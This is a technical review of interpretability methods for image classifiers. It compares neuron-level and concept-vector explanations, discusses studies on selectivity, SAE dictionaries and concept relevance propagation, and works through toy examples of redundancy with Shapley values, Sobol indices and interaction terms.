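A negative α penalizes selectivity, so training produces less of it, and a positive α increases it. For a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57 to 53.60 per cent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the added term. For a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no loss of accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of about 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity made every network tested worse.

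The penalty might have only moved class selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the directions with the highest class selectivity. In the earlier layers, these directions also became less selective as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply moved. In the last two convolutional layers, the most selective directions stayed about as selective as before, so the evidence for a class may still lie along a few directions there, though not along neurons. The strongest class-specific effects have also appeared in this part of a network, in Bau and colleagues' experiments on the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

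The objection is a good one against the general claim that classifiers need class-selective neurons. It is weaker against attribution, which concerns the network that made the prediction, not others that might have been trained instead. If removing the bed neuron changes the label from "bedroom" to something else, this network depended on that neuron for that picture. Like the 2018 study, the experiment dealt with selectivity for classes, not concepts. Leavitt and Morcos mention a study of a simple feature, edge orientation, in which Ukita (2018) found that removing highly selective neurons did more damage than removing less selective ones.

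In a later experiment, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) chose neurons by broad categories of content instead of by the classifier's own classes. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* borrows its method from brain research, where scientists look for regions that respond to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. The researchers showed the kinds of picture used in those brain studies to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, and found groups of neurons selective for each of the four categories. They then trained a linear layer on top of the network to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The correct class was among its five highest-scoring answers for 61.5 per cent of the pictures.

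Prince and colleagues set every face-selective neuron in the network to zero and recorded the loss of accuracy for each of the 1,000 classes. They did the same for the other three groups and compared the lists of losses. The average correlation between two lists was 0.02. For faces and scenes it was −0.21, so classes that lost more accuracy from one removal tended to lose slightly less from the other. Prince and colleagues report that each removal impaired the recognition of particular classes, which is evidence that the near-zero correlations did not arise merely because the removals had small, random effects.

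The experiment shows that groups of neurons can have separate roles even in a network trained without labels, but it provides little evidence about single neurons. In one late layer, 35.7 per cent of neurons were selective for one of the four categories, so each ablation probably removed a large group. Removing a large group comes closer to removing a concept such as "face" from the whole network, although it also removes anything else those neurons represent.

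## Why a concept may explain a prediction better than a neuron

An analyst can divide the toy layer's zebra logit of 4.5 by neuron or by concept. Removing one neuron at a time, with zero as the baseline, gives +7 for neuron 1 and −2.5 for neuron 2. Removing one concept at a time gives 4.5 for stripes and 0 for grass. Both pairs of numbers add up to 4.5 because they come from the same four terms:

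| | Stripes | Grass | Neuron's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Neuron 2 | −1.5 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Concept's contribution | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

Each term is the product of the concept's coefficient, the neuron's entry in the concept vector, and the neuron's weight for "zebra". For stripes in neuron 1, that is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The sum of a row is one neuron's contribution, which includes terms from both concepts, and the sum of a column is one concept's contribution across both neurons.

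Both accounts are exact, but they help with different predictions. Suppose a second photograph has the same stripes and twice as much grass. Its activation is (8, 7), so the neurons now contribute 8 and −3.5, and the logit is still 4.5. Someone could predict this from the concept account of the first photograph, because grass contributes nothing, but not from the neurons' contributions alone. They could also correctly predict from the concept account that half as much stripe would halve the logit. But an engineer who wants to shrink the network by deleting neuron 1 needs the neuron account. The first photograph's logit would fall to −2.5, which can't be worked out from the concept contributions alone (4.5 for stripes and 0 for grass).

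Most people who ask why a photograph was labeled "zebra" are asking about things in the photograph, so they would want the concept account. Whether it works as well in a real network depends on three claims: neurons often have no single meaning, the evidence for one concept is spread over many neurons, and people find a short list of things they can name easier to use than a list of neurons. Each claim has some evidence behind it, but also exceptions.

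### Whether a neuron or a concept has one meaning

Some neurons clearly respond to unrelated things, such as the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Whether other neurons do depends on which descriptions an analyst accepts. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) examines filter 361 in one layer of a VGG-16. The filter responds to the thin white letters of watermarks, and it helps the network recognise safes, whistles, mops and screws because many ImageNet photographs of these objects carry a watermark. It also responds to a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. The filter is polysemantic if the analyst can only use the descriptions "watermark", "whiskers" and "web", but "thin white strokes" covers all three.

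*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* formally defines a concept as a set of examples, so the set of inputs that activate a neuron is itself a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. By this definition, a neuron is polysemantic only relative to the concepts people have words for.

A broad meaning may still be of little use in an explanation. If an analyst reports that white strokes contributed to "safe", the reader can't tell whether the network relied on a watermark or on part of the safe itself. The difference matters because a classifier that relies on watermarks may fail on photographs without them. A concept vector for watermarks alone would be more useful, if the analyst could find one.

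The names of both neurons and concepts also depend on the images used to find them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used Network Dissection to name 123 neurons in a ResNet18 that classifies scenes, once with each of two collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. Sixty of the neurons got very different names. Neuron 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector using ADE20k and a horse detector using Pascal.

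Concept vectors were no more stable. For each of 32 concepts found in both Pascal and ADE20k, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on each collection. The vectors recognised their concepts reasonably well, but the two vectors for the same concept were, on average, almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the collections differ too much in content. For example, dogs appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of the ADE20k images.

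This is a bigger problem for concept ablation than for neuron ablation. Correcting a neuron's name doesn't change its measured contribution, but using a different vector for a concept changes what the ablation removes. The two vectors for "box" had a cosine similarity of 0.086, so projecting out one would usually leave most of the activity along the other.

### When a concept needs several neurons

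Fong and Vedaldi's experiments suggested that representing a concept can take from eight to more than a hundred filters. *A Geometric View* explains why one filter may not be enough. It deals with the entries of a ReLU SAE, but an ordinary ReLU neuron has the same form relative to the layer before it. Both are active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other.

Suppose a layer's activation is a single number, which is 1 when a picture has narrow stripes, 3 when it has medium stripes and 5 when it has wide stripes. An entry that is active above 4 picks out wide stripes. No single entry can pick out medium stripes, because each entry is active on only one side of a threshold, and any side that includes 3 also includes 1 or 5. Two entries can pick them out together if one is active above 2 and the other below 4, since only medium stripes activate both.

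The general conditions use the convex hull of a set of points, which is the smallest region that contains the points and every straight line between them. One entry can separate a concept only if the convex hull of the concept's examples doesn't touch the convex hull of the other examples. Several entries that must all be active can separate it under a weaker condition, that no other example lies inside or at the edge of the concept's convex hull. The concept "unusually narrow or wide stripes" doesn't meet even the weaker condition, because its hull runs from 1 to 5 and contains the medium stripes. An analyst could still represent it with two entries, one active below 2 and the other above 4, and count the concept as present when either is active.

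Combinations also greatly increase the number of concepts a layer could represent. If each concept uses one or two units, 256 units could represent at most 256 + 32,640 = 32,896 concepts, far more than the 1,197 in Broden, the collection Fong and Vedaldi used. The actual number may be lower, because some pairs of units may never be active together or may not correspond to anything meaningful.

These results explain why an analyst might need to combine neurons, but they don't show that a dictionary of concept vectors is the best combination. They concern which representations can exist and whether an entry is active, but not whether training finds those representations or how much an entry contributes to a logit. Experiments also provide evidence that neurons are not arbitrary directions, since removing a neuron hurt performance on a single class more than removing a random direction did.

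### What people gain from concepts

*CRAFT* (2023), which introduced the NMF method of the same name, tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's output. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images, each shown with the classifier's prediction and an explanation, and then guessed the classifier's output for seven new images without explanations. The utility score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

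The three tasks in the experiments were to spot a bias in a classifier of huskies and wolves, learn how a classifier tells leaves apart, and understand a classifier's mistakes on two kinds of fox. The table compares CRAFT with ACE, the clustering method, and with the best of six heatmap methods for each task. CRAFT normally shows what a concept looks like and where it is in the image. The second row is for CRAFT without the location.

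| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without locations | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Best heatmap | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

With CRAFT's explanations, participants correctly predicted 91 to 97 per cent of the classifier's outputs on husky and wolf images, depending on the session, compared with 56 to 66 per cent without explanations. On leaves, participants did only slightly better with CRAFT than with the best heatmap. On foxes, they averaged 52 per cent with CRAFT, which was worse than the 60 per cent averaged by participants without explanations. The groups who saw concepts had only 22 to 32 people each, so the small differences on leaves may be due to chance.

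Another experiment, from the CRAFT paper, tested whether people could tell what a concept's images have in common. Thirty-six machine-learning experts and 37 other volunteers saw sets of five image crops from one class. Four of the crops shared a concept, and the participants had to pick out the fifth. The experts were right 70 per cent of the time and the others 61 per cent, while guessing would give 20 per cent. The researchers then split concepts into narrower ones by taking the tenth of the images with the highest coefficients and applying NMF to their activations at an earlier layer. Accuracy rose to 75 per cent for the experts and 67 per cent for the others, though the improvement was statistically significant only for the non-experts.

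The CRAFT experiments are good evidence that people can recognise and use concepts, but they didn't include explanations based on neurons. The rating study for FaCT did, and raters found the concepts easier to interpret, but that doesn't mean the concepts help someone predict the network's output.

Too many concepts may also overwhelm the reader. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online. Participants saw an image and ticked which of 8, 16 or 32 listed concepts were in it. The software used these answers to score four possible classes. A separate group saw ten example images for a class instead of a list of concepts. The table's last column gives the share of images for which the network's class scored highest or, in the example group, for which the participant guessed that class.

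| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example images | n/a | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Ramaswamy and colleagues used only images for which ticking the right concepts would have led to the network's class, so perfect recognition would have given 100 per cent in the last column. The shortfall therefore comes from people missing concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. Longer lists took participants more time without improving the result, and even eight concepts gave only a small advantage over example images. That advantage may not be real, since the standard deviations among participants were more than 20 points.

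The participants were asked to choose between lists of 4 to 64 concepts, knowing how often each kind of explanation matched the network. Of these participants, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6 per cent preferred 64. The scores in this study came from a weighted sum fitted to the network's predictions rather than from ablation, but a long list is hard to read either way.

A short list can consist of either concepts or the most important neurons. Bau and colleagues' top four neurons for "ski resort", including those for snow and mountains, make a readable explanation. Concepts have an advantage when a few of them account for more of the logit than the same number of neurons would. In the toy layer, stripes alone account for all 4.5, the same total as both neurons together.

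The network may also have been unable to use the concepts on the list. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the network recognises these objects and infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers for the concepts in Broden on the activations of a ResNet18, and scored them with a measure of precision that adjusts for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for the scene classes that the concepts are meant to explain. For "bathroom", each of the top five concepts was harder to recognise than the room.

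That comparison puts the concepts at a slight disadvantage, because the scene classifier's whole network was trained on the scenes, while the concepts had only a linear classifier. It still gives reason to doubt explanations based on correlations with human labels. Ablation is a better test because it measures the effect of removing the concept's direction from the network, although that direction may not represent what its name suggests.

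### How well dictionary entries match their names

Klotz and colleagues trained four kinds of SAE for two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, using images of birds and everyday scenes. The SAEs had dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 entries. The researchers then compared which images activated each entry with the labels people had given the images.

The simplest comparison picks the single entry that agrees best with a label such as "striped belly". Klotz and colleagues also allowed groups of up to three entries, and counted the attribute as present if any entry in the group was active. Their procedure chooses the best entry, sets aside the labelled images that activate it, and looks for another entry that matches the remaining ones. It stops early if adding an entry doesn't improve the match.

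With CLIP, groups of entries matched the labels better than single entries for all four kinds of SAE. This supports the objection that a dictionary may split one human concept into several entries, in which case removing one entry can understate the concept's contribution. A general entry can also stay inactive on certain examples because more specialised entries cover them, and two concepts that often occur together can merge into one entry. Even the groups did much worse on the bird images than linear classifiers trained directly on the activations, so the activations contained information about the attributes that the entries didn't isolate.

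Agreement with labels could come from something that merely accompanies the attribute, which is why Klotz and colleagues also tested the entries on their edited pairs of images. The score for a dictionary is

change in the entries for the added attribute − change in the entries for the removed attribute

where each change is the average over all pairs, counting +1 when a group switches on and −1 when it switches off. If the entries for "striped" switched on in 60 per cent of the pairs, the entries for "solid" switched off in 50 per cent, and nothing else changed, the score would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. For everyday scenes, the edits only remove objects, so the score uses only the second term.

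The dictionary size beyond which the score on edited pairs fell depended on the kind of SAE and the images. For Top-k SAEs trained on bird images, agreement with the labels rose until the dictionary had 2,048 entries, while the score on edited pairs peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, agreement levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 entries, and for three of the four kinds of SAE the score on edited pairs fell in larger dictionaries. The fourth kind, the Matryoshka SAE, nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Its score kept improving up to 2,048 entries but was lower overall. An analyst who chooses a dictionary by its agreement with labels may therefore choose one that is too large.

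Automatic scores for how closely an entry tracks a single concept don't solve this problem. One common score barely distinguished trained SAEs from an untrained one or from random activations, and another failed in the same way on the bird images. The tests with labels and edited pairs did distinguish them. But none of these tests uses a class score, so an entry can pass them all and still contribute nothing to a predicted label.

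Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that the usual way to name an entry, by looking at the parts of images where it is most active, can be misleading. CLIP's image model is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and lets each patch draw on information from all the others. An entry can therefore be active at one patch because of something elsewhere in the image. One entry, which Han and colleagues call "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. It responded to spilled pills together with a frowning face, and depended little on the floor itself.

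Han and colleagues traced the entry's activation back through the network to find the patches that caused it. To check the result, they added patches one after another to a blank image and recorded how fast the entry's activation recovered. It recovered much faster when they added the patches in order of traced importance than when they added them in order of the entry's activation at each patch.

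They also inspected the first 100 entries in each layer by hand. Entries whose activity was far from its cause were rare before layer 9 and made up about 14 per cent at layer 22. They acknowledge that the inspection was subjective, but it suggests that looking at the most active patches works for most entries and fails for a sizeable minority in late layers. Naming neurons instead would not avoid this problem, because the patches share information before an SAE is applied, so a transformer's neurons can also be active far from the cause.

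The method links an entry to the pixels that activate it, while ablation links the entry to the class score. An explanation such as "the pills contributed to this label" needs both links. Han and colleagues tested only the link to the pixels.

### Several concept accounts of the same logit

A more fundamental objection is that the analyst chooses the dictionary. The toy layer's activation of (7, 5) has only one division by neuron, but its division by concept depends on which vectors are available:

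| Dictionary | Stripes | Grass | Third concept | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes and grass | 4.5 | 0 | n/a | 0 |
| Stripes only | 5.7 | n/a | n/a | −1.2 |
| Stripes, grass and (1, 1), with coefficients (2, 0, 3) | 3.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 4.5, so the total can't show which dictionary is right. Only the first row matches how I built the example, and someone analyzing a real network has no known correct answer to compare against.

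Real dictionaries also vary between training runs, as *Archetypal SAE* showed. *CRAFT* acknowledges that NMF can have more than one solution too, although its results varied little between runs. The analyst also chooses the layer, and *CRAFT* notes that concepts that are separate at one layer can merge at another. By contrast, the neurons at a given layer of a trained network are the same for every analyst.

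Attributing a prediction to neurons also leaves no residual, because together the neurons make up the whole activation. An attribution to concepts can list the residual as a separate item, as in "stripes 5.7, unexplained −1.2". The total is then correct and readers can see that something is missing, but they can't tell that the missing part is grass.

A concept's contribution can vary with how the concepts are extracted, but this doesn't make the neuron account easier to understand. An analyst can reduce the problem by repeating the extraction with other starting values and dictionary sizes, and reporting only contributions that stay roughly the same. A contribution that changes from 3.0 to 5.7 depending on the dictionary is weak evidence about the network, even if each value is exact.

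### Explanations that keep the neurons

Some researchers keep the neurons and try to make them easier to interpret. Concept relevance propagation, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, treats each channel as a concept. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a class's logit and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Each neuron j divides its relevance R among its inputs in proportion to what they supplied:

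relevance passed from j to input i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the input's activation times its weight, and zⱼ is the sum over all inputs. In the toy layer, the zebra logit receives 7 from neuron 1 and −2.5 from neuron 2, for a total of 4.5. Passing back a relevance of 4.5 assigns (7 / 4.5) × 4.5 = 7 to neuron 1 and −2.5 to neuron 2, which match the effects of removing each neuron. At earlier layers, a neuron's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it.

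To explain one channel, Achtibat and colleagues block the relevance of all other channels in its layer and pass the rest back to the pixels. The heatmap shows which parts of the image contributed to the prediction through that channel. They illustrate the channel with images in which it was most relevant to a chosen class, rather than images that activate it most. For filter 361, these images show whiskers for "puma" and watermarks for "safe". A neuron with several uses can thus have a clear meaning for each class without a new dictionary.

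The method also shows that merging neurons into one concept could hide differences in how they affect a prediction. Four filters in a VGG-16 all respond to buttons or keys, so an analyst might group them into one "button" concept. For "remote control", the two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and a filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth filter mattered little for either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". A single "button" concept would add these effects together and lose the distinction the network uses to tell the classes apart.

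Achtibat and colleagues also tested their explanations on people. They trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a black border around the image, and asked participants whether the border had affected a prediction. With concept relevance propagation, participants answered correctly in 89.1 per cent of the cases where it had and 72.6 per cent of those where it had not. With the next best method, a heatmap called Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9 and 52.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Participants rated concept relevance propagation the least clear of the five kinds of explanation tested, even though they did best with it.

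CRAFT's concept vectors and Achtibat and colleagues' channels each helped people more than heatmaps did in at least one task. Both came with example images showing what the network had detected, so the benefit may come from the examples rather than from replacing neurons with concept vectors. The two studies used different tasks, so comparing their scores can't show which kind of explanation is better.

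Achtibat and colleagues accept that a concept may need several filters. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, respond by linking neurons across layers. For a given image, they start with neurons whose activation is in the top 1 per cent compared with other images. They set one of these neurons to zero and see which neurons in the next layer become much less active. They keep a link only if the images that most activate the two neurons also overlap more than average, and repeat the process from each new neuron. The linked neurons form a circuit, which should represent one concept. For a picture of a scoreboard, they found 17 circuits, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

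Kwon and colleagues then removed the neurons in the circuits for 100 random ImageNet images. They compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random neurons or neurons outside the circuits. The table gives the average logit.

| Network | Nothing removed | Circuit neurons removed | Neurons outside the circuits removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 16.12 | 15.66 |
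| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 14.58 | 13.80 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.93 | 19.03 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.88 | 15.01 |

The circuits contain neurons that matter for these images. However, the circuits start from neurons that respond unusually strongly to the image, whereas many random neurons will be nearly inactive, so removing the random ones changes little. Removing equally active neurons, chosen without regard to the links, would have shown whether the links add anything. The drop also doesn't show that each circuit represents one concept, and Kwon and colleagues note that a concept may be spread over several circuits.

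In their study of 33 people, 70 per cent agreed that the circuits captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than VCC, a method that links concept vectors across layers. This is one of the few comparisons in which people judged neurons against concept vectors, and the result favours neurons. But the study was small and measured people's impressions. It also compared two complete methods, so the preference may have little to do with whether they used neurons or vectors.

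### The missing comparison

A direct test would remove SAE entries and single neurons from the same layer of a vision model and compare the effects on the same images. None of the ablation studies described so far does this. Sharma removed SAE entries from a ConvNeXt but no neurons, while Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues removed neurons without extracting a dictionary. The studies used different networks and outputs, so comparing their results would give little evidence about which kind of part explains a prediction better.

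Even in a direct test, a larger effect would not be enough to show which explanation is better. In the toy layer, removing neuron 1 lowers the logit by 7 and removing stripes lowers it by only 4.5, yet stripes explain the prediction better to someone looking at the photograph. A more useful test would give people the names and contributions of either the neurons or the concepts, and ask them to predict how the logit changes when someone edits the stripes or the grass in a new picture.

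## When two concepts carry the same evidence

Ablating one concept leaves everything else in place, which may include other evidence for the same label. If a network can recognise a bird by its beak or by its feathers, removing "beak" from the activation for a whole bird may change nothing, even though the beak alone would have been enough. A contribution of zero can therefore mean that the head doesn't use the concept or that something else supplies the same evidence. Redundancy may be one reason removing single dictionary entries had so little effect in Sharma's aircraft study.

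### Four sources of redundancy

Several neurons may represent one concept. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 when an image contains fur, and the head computes a logit of 4 × min(a₁ + a₂ + a₃, 1). Setting any one or two neurons to zero leaves the logit at 4. The concept vector for fur is (1, 1, 1), so subtracting it sets all three neurons to zero, and the logit falls to 0. Concept ablation therefore measures an effect that ablating one or two neurons misses, as long as the vector covers all the neurons involved.

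A dictionary may also split one concept across several entries that point in nearly the same direction. In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) extracted 70 concepts from an animal classifier. When two concept vectors had a dot product above 0.95, they removed one of them, which left 53. These near-copies appeared even though the training penalised similar concept vectors.

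When two concept vectors are nearly identical, subtracting one concept's share of the activation leaves the other's in place, so the measured effect is too small. Projecting out one vector removes most of both concepts. If two vectors of length one have a dot product of 0.95, projecting out the first leaves the second with about 31 per cent of its length. An analyst could instead remove the first concept while keeping the activation's dot product with the second vector unchanged. If the activation's dot products with the two vectors were equal to begin with, this edit has to move the activation about three times as far as projection does, so it is more likely to produce an activation that no real image would.

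Two concepts, such as the beak and the feathers, may each be enough for the head to predict the class. A better dictionary can't remove this redundancy because it comes from how the head uses the concepts. Merging the two would hide a distinction that people can see and that the network may need for other classes.

Finally, later layers may compensate for a removal. Suppose the logit is A + B, where A is a concept's activity and B is a later neuron's output, ReLU(3 − A). If A is 4, B is 0 and the logit is 4. Setting A to 0 raises B to 3, so the logit falls only to 3. Ablation therefore gives A a contribution of 1, although A supplied the entire logit. Unlike the feathers, which are already active before an analyst removes the beak, B becomes active only because of the removal.

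Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, found that removing neurons from VGG-16 can activate others that were inactive. They studied pruning methods, which look for a small set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they kept 10 per cent of the neurons. One method removed only active neurons, each time choosing the one with the smallest estimated effect. About 69 per cent of the neurons it kept had been inactive when the intact network processed the image.

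Khakzar and colleagues designed that method to produce this result, so the 69 per cent is weak evidence about ordinary ablation. An existing pruning method is more informative because it wasn't designed for this purpose. About 8 per cent of the neurons it selected had been inactive, even with the starting values that kept it closest to the original activity. Both methods remove most of the network, so the study doesn't show how much compensation follows the removal of a single concept. Compensation is better known from language models, where researchers call it self-repair.

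An analyst can look for compensation by recording the later activations before and after a removal. The analyst can also repeat the removal while holding the later neurons at their original values. In the example, holding B at zero gives the full drop of 4.

### Redundancy behind a linear head

At the penultimate layer, the effects on a logit of removing different concepts add up, so one concept can't make up for the loss of another. Redundancy can still appear in the probability or the label, as it did for the fire engine. Removing red lowered the probability by 0.35 and removing the ladder lowered it by 0.15, but removing both lowered it by 0.79 and changed the label. An analyst who removed one concept at a time and looked only at labels would conclude that neither mattered.

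If a concept has duplicate entries in the dictionary and the head is linear, the concept's contribution is split among them. In the toy layer, stripes contribute 4.5 to the zebra logit. If the dictionary had two identical entries for stripes, each with half the coefficient, each would contribute 2.25. A concept that contributes 3 would then rank above both, although it ranks below stripes when stripes have a single entry. The analyst can recover the correct 4.5 by adding the duplicates' contributions, but only if they recognise the entries as duplicates.

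### Either concept or both

At earlier layers, the logit itself can show redundancy. Let v(S) be the logit when only the concepts in the set S remain and the analyst has removed all the others. We can compare two heads, each with two concepts and a logit of 4 for the intact image:

- Either suffices: the "bird" logit is 4 if the beak, the feathers or both are present, and 0 otherwise.
- Both needed: the "zebra" logit is 4 if stripes and a horse shape are both present, and 0 otherwise.

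Ablating concepts one at a time can give them too little or too much total credit. In the bird case, removing either concept alone doesn't change the logit, but removing both changes it by 4, so the single effects add up to 0 instead of 4. In the zebra case, removing either concept or both changes the logit by 4, so the single effects add up to 8 instead of 4.

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides the logit so that the shares have the right total. It averages a concept's effect over all the sets of other concepts that might be present:

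φᵢ = Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here m is the number of concepts, and the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain concept i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the concepts in S come before i if the analyst adds the concepts in a random order. An ordinary ablation uses only one of these terms, in which S contains all the other concepts. With two concepts, the formula becomes

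φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)]

For the beak, this is ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, and for stripes, it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. The other concept in each pair also gets 2. The shares correctly add up to 4, but they are the same in both cases.

This follows from two properties of the Shapley value. Efficiency means that the shares add up to v(all) − v(none), and symmetry means that two concepts with interchangeable effects get equal shares. If these are the only two concepts, any score with both properties must give each of them 2. Integrated gradients also gives 2 and 2 if the heads compute 4 × min(u₁ + u₂, 1) and 4 × ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1), with both coefficients equal to 1.

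### Shapley values for concepts

ConceptSHAP, the score that Yeh and colleagues introduced, applies the Shapley formula to a set of concepts. Its v(S) is a measure of how much of the network's accuracy the concepts in S can recover, which they call completeness. To calculate it, they first take the dot products of the activation with the concept vectors and set small values to zero. A small trained network turns these numbers back into an activation, and the original head classifies it. Completeness is then

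(accuracy from the concepts alone − chance) / (accuracy of the original network − chance)

A completeness of 1 means the concepts recover all of the accuracy. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a classifier that combines m yes-or-no concepts by exclusive or, so changing any one concept changes the answer. Predicting from all but one of the concepts is no better than guessing, so completeness is 0 until the last concept is added. The Shapley formula then gives each concept 1/m.

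ConceptSHAP differs from ablation because it uses the best possible reconstruction for each set of concepts. If grass appeared in every zebra photograph and nowhere else, the reconstruction could use "grass" to restore the activity for stripes, and grass would get credit even if the head ignored it. ConceptSHAP therefore measures what can be predicted from the concepts, so its scores reflect redundancy in the images as well as in the head.

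Yeh and colleagues applied the score to an Inception-V3 that recognised 50 kinds of animal with 90 per cent accuracy. A grass texture was important for recognising squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, and an oval head with large black eyes was important for rabbits, squirrels and weasels.

In a separate experiment on film reviews, Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a combined completeness of 0.97. One covered direct criticism, such as "wasting my time", and another covered milder negative wording. Adding typical phrases for direct criticism to the test reviews lowered the average sentiment score, where higher is more positive, from 0.516 to 0.103. Phrases for the milder concept lowered it only to 0.364, but that concept had the higher ConceptSHAP score, 0.306 against 0.280. Yeh and colleagues suggest that it helps with weakly negative reviews that the other concept doesn't explain well.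 A concept with a large effect can thus get less credit than one with a smaller effect if other concepts overlap with it more. However, the two ConceptSHAP scores differ only slightly, and the four published scores add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, so they are probably approximations.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires v for all 2ᵐ sets of concepts, or about nine quadrillion sets for 53 concepts. In *Instance-wise or Class-wise?*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) reduced this number with their neighbour Shapley method, which considers only a concept's neighbours. They divided each image into segments and grouped similar segments into concepts. They measured a segment's contribution as the change in the logit when they removed its pixels, and averaged this change over combinations of segments that were either next to it in the image or similar to it. They then averaged the results over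 a class's images to score each concept.

Neighbours are a reasonable choice because they often depend on one another. Li and colleagues give the example of a guitar's strings, which distinguish it from a violin only if its body is also visible. Similar segments, such as two wheels of a car, may substitute for each other. But a bird's beak and its webbed feet are neither close together nor alike. If the method varies only the beak's neighbours, the feet stay in the picture, and the beak can get a score of zero even though it would have been enough for the prediction without them.

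Li and colleagues report that their method outperformed earlier concept-based methods. One of their criteria was how well the scores of the top concepts correlated with the drop in the output when they removed each concept alone. In the bird case, that drop is zero for both concepts, so this criterion can't be used to identify a score that correctly credits both.

### Sobol indices

*CRAFT* estimates importance from how much the logit varies when the concepts' strengths vary at random. It multiplies each coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuilds the activation and runs the head. After many runs, an analyst can calculate two Sobol indices for each concept:

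first-order index = Var(E[y | Mᵢ]) / Var(y)

total index = E[Var(y | all masks except Mᵢ)] / Var(y)

Here y is the logit and Mᵢ is the mask for concept i. The first-order index is the share of the variance in y that the concept explains by itself. *CRAFT* uses the total index, which also includes the concept's interactions with other concepts.

When each mask is 0 or 1 with probability one half, both indices are easy to calculate by hand. In the bird case, the logit is 4 in three of the four combinations and 0 in the fourth, so its variance is 3. The average logit is 4 with the beak present and 2 with it absent. The variance of these two averages is 1, so the beak's first-order index is 1/3. For its total index, we fix the feathers and vary the beak. The logit's variance is 0 if the feathers are present and 4 if they are absent. These variances average 2, and dividing by the overall variance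 of 3 gives a total index of 2/3.

The zebra case also gives 1/3 and 2/3, because it is the bird case with present and absent swapped and high and low logits swapped, and neither swap changes a variance. Letting the masks take any value between 0 and 1 doesn't distinguish the cases either. With the two heads used above for integrated gradients, the indices are 0.4 and 0.6 in both cases. The gap between the first-order and total indices shows that the concepts interact, but not whether they replace each other or depend on each other.

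Sobol indices also differ from contributions when the head is linear. If two concepts contribute 3 and 1 to the logit, their indices are 0.9 and 0.1, because variance grows with the square of the contribution. If the dictionary splits the larger concept into two equal entries, each contributes 1.5 and has an index of about 0.41. These sum to about 0.82 instead of 0.9, so splitting a concept reduces its combined index too. An index also has no sign, so a concept that lowers the logit can rank as high as one that raises it.

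### Removing concepts together

Removing the two concepts separately and then together is enough to tell the cases apart. The interaction term is

v(1 and 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

The interaction between the two concepts is 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4 for the bird and 4 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +4 for the zebra. A negative value means that the concepts partly replace each other, and a positive value means that each adds more when the other is present. The table also includes a head in which each concept adds 2.

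| | Either suffices | Both needed | Each adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing one concept | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Effect of removing both | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value of each | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First-order Sobol index of each | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Total Sobol index of each | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Interaction term | −4 | +4 | 0 |

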